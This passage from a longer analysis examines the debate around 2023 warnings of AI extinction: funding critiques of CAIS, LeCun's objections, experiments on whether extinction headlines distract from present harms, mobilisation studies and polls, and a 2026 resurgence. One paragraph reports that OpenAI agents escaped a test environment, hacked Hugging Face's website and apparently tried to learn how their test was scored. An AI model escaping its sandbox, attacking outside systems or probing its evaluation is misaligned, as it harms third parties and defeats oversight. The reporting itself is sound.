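Hendrycks's essay is a good test of the complaint about missing context. TIME named his post at CAIS but not CAIS's funders. According to Techdirt, more than 90% of CAIS's money came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which is closely tied to effective altruism. TIME should have added a line under the essay telling readers this.

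In print, Hendrycks began the essay by saying that "a broad coalition of AI experts" had recently released a statement about extinction. Many experts had signed it, but the essay omitted that his own organisation wrote and released it. This omission mattered more than that of a donor's name, because readers needed the information to judge how independent the essay was from the statement. Weiss-Blatt also points out that Hendrycks became an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which tied him to a business building the technology he was warning about.

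Her totals need careful reading. In 2023 she estimated that effective altruists had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014, and a year later Techdirt put the figure at $1.6 billion. Much of the increase is a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. That donation also undermines her earlier statement that Musk supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds, since it accounts for almost all of the $674 million she later attributes to the institute.

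Noah Giansiracusa went further in Fast Company Middle East's *Will AI wipe out humanity?*, arguing that the two movements had "engineered" the extinction story. He wrote that effective altruists needed to recover their reputation after Bankman-Fried's disgrace in late 2022, and that ChatGPT gave them the opportunity. Mowshowitz quoted the statistician Nate Silver's reply that this would be "a hell of long con", since the movements had been talking about AI risk for 10 or 20 years. Giansiracusa himself calls the subject their "yearslong preoccupation", so at most the scandal gave them a reason to talk about it more.

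Another version of the charge is that AI companies talk up the risk of extinction for publicity, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that this was "demonstrably false" because the concerns are older than OpenAI and Anthropic. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. The suspicion returned in 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. Axios reported that many people saw this as either a communications disaster or deliberate fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning, because he had resigned and was accusing his former employers of recklessness.

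The concern is too old to have been invented in 2023, though money may have amplified it. Funding also matters when counting opinions, because ten organisations with one donor may not be ten independent voices. The same goes for sceptics, so readers of *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* might ask who funds the Abundance Institute and the R Street Institute, where Weiss-Blatt's co-authors worked. But a donor's identity cannot settle whether competition would produce selfish AIs, and Boudry, Friederich and Cowen did more damage to Hendrycks's case by addressing his arguments.

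### The dispute over extinction itself

Other well-known remarks from that summer address the extinction claim without mentioning the cover. At a press event in Paris on 13 June, Yann LeCun called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that LeCun had "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought it would take many years. He considered the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". He said AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and if it turned out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it." He added that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because turbojets did not exist yet, and that engineers later made them extremely reliable.

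Hendrycks had already answered the point about the off switch in TIME, where he argued that people may come to depend on a system too heavily to turn it off. The turbojet comparison is also weak, because engineers can learn from an engine that fails on a test stand, but the extinction statement was about a failure that nobody survives. LeCun could reply that dangerous AI will arrive gradually, with smaller accidents to learn from, and much of the disagreement depends on whether that is true.

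His advice not to build unsafe AI looks worse in hindsight. By 2026 Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, yet he still worked at the company. Mowshowitz had reported Daniel Eth's list of reasons why worried researchers carry on. They may believe that someone else would build the AI anyway, that their own project is harmless, or that the benefits are worth the risk.

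Nine days after the Paris event, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Yoshua Bengio and Tegmark in public in Canada on whether AI research poses an existential threat. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience thought it did in the opening vote. The two sides have continued to disagree since. Fox News later quoted the columnist Stephen Witt. Bengio had told Witt in 2024 that he had trouble sleeping because an AI might engineer a pathogen to wipe out humanity. Witt's column also included Meta's AI chief, who expected a new era of prosperity. The Fox writer predicted that readers would remember the man who couldn't sleep, which illustrates Weiss-Blatt's point about frightening stories.

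Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, told ABC News in July that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". In remarks reproduced in the institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), she said that current systems were akin to applied statistics and had no deeper understanding, empathy or sentience. But the case for worry does not depend on machines being conscious. Tegmark had written in TIME that if superintelligence drove humanity extinct, it would probably be because it was competent and had the wrong goals. Myers West was also describing the systems of 2023, while the warning was about later ones, and Axios has since reported "breathtaking leaps" in AI's autonomy and hacking ability.

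Her request for analysis was better justified, because the one-sentence statement contained none. Her institute, AI Now, has remained sceptical, though its target has shifted. In 2025 it criticised AI companies for constantly claiming that human-level AI was months or weeks away and using that claim to attract investment.

The most common complaint was that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. CJR quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who compared AI executives to a Scooby-Doo villain, shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and biased systems. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that uncertainty grows so fast over time that planning around long-range forecasts is impractical. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) considered other AI risks just as important and much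 more urgent. It argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do anything a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. This is a strong argument about what to tackle first but a weaker reason to ignore extinction, since AI could cause a catastrophe by helping somebody make a biological weapon.

CAIS replied that the two sets of problems have some of the same solutions. Its newsletter endorsed human oversight of automated systems and legal liability for developers, a proposal it took from Myers West's own institute. If companies had to pay for the damage their AI caused, they would have a reason to prevent both copyright infringement and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz complained that the list lacked the measures most likely to prevent extinction. He had a point, because nobody could collect damages after extinction, even if the prospect of paying them may make a company behave better where accidents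 are survivable.

The two groups therefore agree on some policies and disagree on others. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described their conflict as partly about identity, with people choosing a side as well as a policy. Neither the complaint nor the reply establishes whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms, which experiments would need to test.

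John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, took a position between the camps. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the magazine in 1945, and it sets the Doomsday Clock, which judges each year how close humanity is to destroying itself. Mecklin told CJR that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take AI's dangers seriously and begin to manage them. He also said that experts disagreed about whether machine superintelligence would ever exist, and that the clock's board had discussed those disagreements. His interviewers went further, suggesting that journalists might have to get used to covering AI as an existential story because experts were debating whether it threatened human existence. That debate alone is a weak reason, since experts can debate a very unlikely danger, and a reporter still has to say how likely it is.

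Governments began to respond. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the extinction statement and said his government was looking at it "very carefully". A new American research plan called for work on existential risk. A few months earlier, according to the Center for AI Safety, the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea.

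## What effect have warnings of extinction had on the public?

Nobody appears to have measured how TIME's cover affected the people who saw it. The available evidence is about similar warnings, mainly headlines, articles and public events. These warnings make people somewhat more worried about extinction, but campaigners have found that people are more likely to act when warned about other dangers.

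### Extinction headlines and present harms

The best test of the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists, at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

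Each participant saw five headlines with short introductory texts, except in the control group, which saw nothing. One group read only about existential risk, another only about present harms and another only about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not differ between the groups. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant the impact would be. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

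The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating. An adjusted P value is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
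| AI's capability of causing existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
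| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines modestly raised people's estimate of AI's capacity for catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven remaining figures are positive, whereas most should be negative if the headlines had also distracted people from present harms. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which has a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this fall, but it included only Americans, so a real effect among the British participants remains possible.

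Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that the present harms were more likely. Oddly, they rated the two about equal in impact. Hoes and Gilardi take this as a sign of balanced views, but it may also mean that people give any serious problem a high score, or that they do not really picture extinction when they answer.

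The experiments tested only a small amount of exposure to extinction warnings. By 2024 everyone in them, including the control group, had lived through a year of extinction headlines, so the results can't show what effect the first headlines had. The experiments also measured only individuals' opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A minister with limited time could neglect discrimination by algorithms even if no voter cared less about it than before.

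Longer exposure may change minds more, at least among people new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of attendees with little prior familiarity raised their estimate of the risk after the Harvard event, and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more open to persuasion than people who happen to see a magazine cover.

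### From worry to action

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, wanted to know which warnings would make people act. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it described a "mobilization gap" between the majorities who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI and the few who campaign. It planned to tell different groups about different harms, then measure both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

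The resulting trial, in March 2026, is apparently the study *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, which Weiss-Blatt discussed in her newsletter, as listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology entrepreneur's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the main figures. In the randomised trial, 3,467 British participants read about AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

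The index's top score is exactly 100, so it probably measures each message against the most successful one, and a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. The extinction message came last but may still have moved some people. Weiss-Blatt's headline, "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", is therefore stronger than these figures support. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in Social Change Lab's research, although environmental damage led the index of willingness to act.

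*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) reports a similar result from a test of messages on 1,063 respondents. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have nothing in their own lives to compare with extinction. The two studies disagree about how well warnings of job losses work, so their rankings of the other harms may depend on the wording or the audience.

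The forum post describes the same pattern outside surveys. PauseAI, a group that campaigns about extinction, drew around 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, since signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march, and the town's residents had a specific decision to fight. The post also says that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to win public support for AI safety measures from more than a hundred parliamentarians. The warning may therefore persuade politicians who have time to hear it explained, even if it does little to build a mass movement.

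The AI researcher Andrew Ng welcomed the finding that the extinction message "has largely failed". In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he accused campaigners of surveying people to find whatever would turn them against AI. That criticism is fair when campaigners adopt a worry only because it tests well. But whether a message stirs the public is not evidence of whether it is true.

### What people tell pollsters

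In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults, on behalf of Yahoo News, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% answered somewhat or very likely. Far fewer people mentioned AI when they had to think of causes of extinction themselves. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), 9% of British adults named it, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. The countries and years differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the American question mentioned AI.

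It also seems possible to agree that AI will probably destroy humanity and still like it. In the Yahoo poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano concluded from a representative American sample that extremely negative expectations "are not the norm", as quoted in PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. They found that people were generally positive about AI's impact on their own lives and on society. Someone can answer "somewhat likely" in a poll without holding an extreme view or thinking about the question again.

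Trends are harder to establish. *Effective AI Outreach* cites another YouGov poll, in which 44% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would lead to human extinction. The nine-point gap between this and the 53% might be due entirely to wording rather than a change in opinion, because "destroy humanity" could include a collapse that leaves survivors.

*Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, from King's College London, covers a broader question, whether AI brings more risks than benefits. The share of British respondents who saw more risks rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. The later survey had 2,055 respondents, according to Responsible AI UK. If the earlier one was about as large, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about three points, so opinion had hardly moved. However, according to the forum post, the Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people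 in five countries and found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years.

None of these changes can be credited to one magazine cover. The British series starts four months after TIME's issue, so it has no figure from before the cover. Over the next three years, people also started using chatbots at work, read about deepfakes and lawsuits, and heard many other warnings. Even a sharp jump in June 2023 would have been hard to attribute, because the cover came out within days of the extinction statement and news reports about it.

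### The lull and the return in 2026

By March 2026 the subject seemed to have faded. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy introduced its podcast interview with Nate Soares by recalling the open letters and draft laws of a few years earlier, and said that "we just stopped talking about the end of the world." Soares was still giving warnings, and had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, which argues that continuing on the present path will almost certainly end the species. *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (Kaste, 2025) covered the book for American public radio the previous September, and the Yahoo poll followed a month later. The lull was therefore mostly in conversation, and the belief itself remained common. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were signing up online content creators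 to reach more people, hoping that AI's rapid progress had made the public more receptive.

Jacob Coxon published his resignation post on 8 September, and two days later it had more than 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team seven months earlier, his warning that "the world is in peril" reached about one million views.

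The companies' own chief executives signed the 2023 extinction statement, whereas few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon, so seniority doesn't explain the difference. But Coxon was accusing two named companies, and Hubinger's quick support came from inside one of them. This made Coxon's warning a dispute about the conduct of particular businesses as well as a forecast.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a closed test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face. Forlini thought this gave the public a tangible example of AI going rogue and doing things that would be crimes if a human were involved. Warnings in 2023 had relied much more on hypothetical cases. The break-in did not threaten human extinction, and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, concluded that August that the agents seemed mainly to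 be trying to find out how their test was scored. But the break-in weakened the argument that AI cannot escape its makers' limits. Later in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives more weight to data centres. They were not a political issue when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. By September 2026, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Two governors who had welcomed the industry, Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, had moved to pause or restrict construction. People already angry with AI companies over their bills may have been more willing to believe that the same companies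 were risking their lives. Sharma's post appeared just as opinion on data centres was turning, which fits this account, but it also came before the Hugging Face break-in, which fits the other explanation equally well.

Luck may have played a large part. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, and so repeat it more. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can start a cascade. It can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 150 million views are no evidence about the probability of extinction. They are weak evidence even of public agreement, since a viewer may have scrolled past or thought the post absurd.

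Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had reacted by calling the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing. Before the end of the month, Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) repeated the older argument that people should look at present harms instead.

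Forlini mainly criticised Coxon for leaving the public with nothing to do. Coxon identified no project to stop and no law to pass, and he addressed his main appeal to other researchers. The journalist Taylor Lorenz warned that such vagueness would increase fear and lead to "terrible policy". Opponents of a local data centre, by contrast, know which building they want to stop and which officials can stop it.
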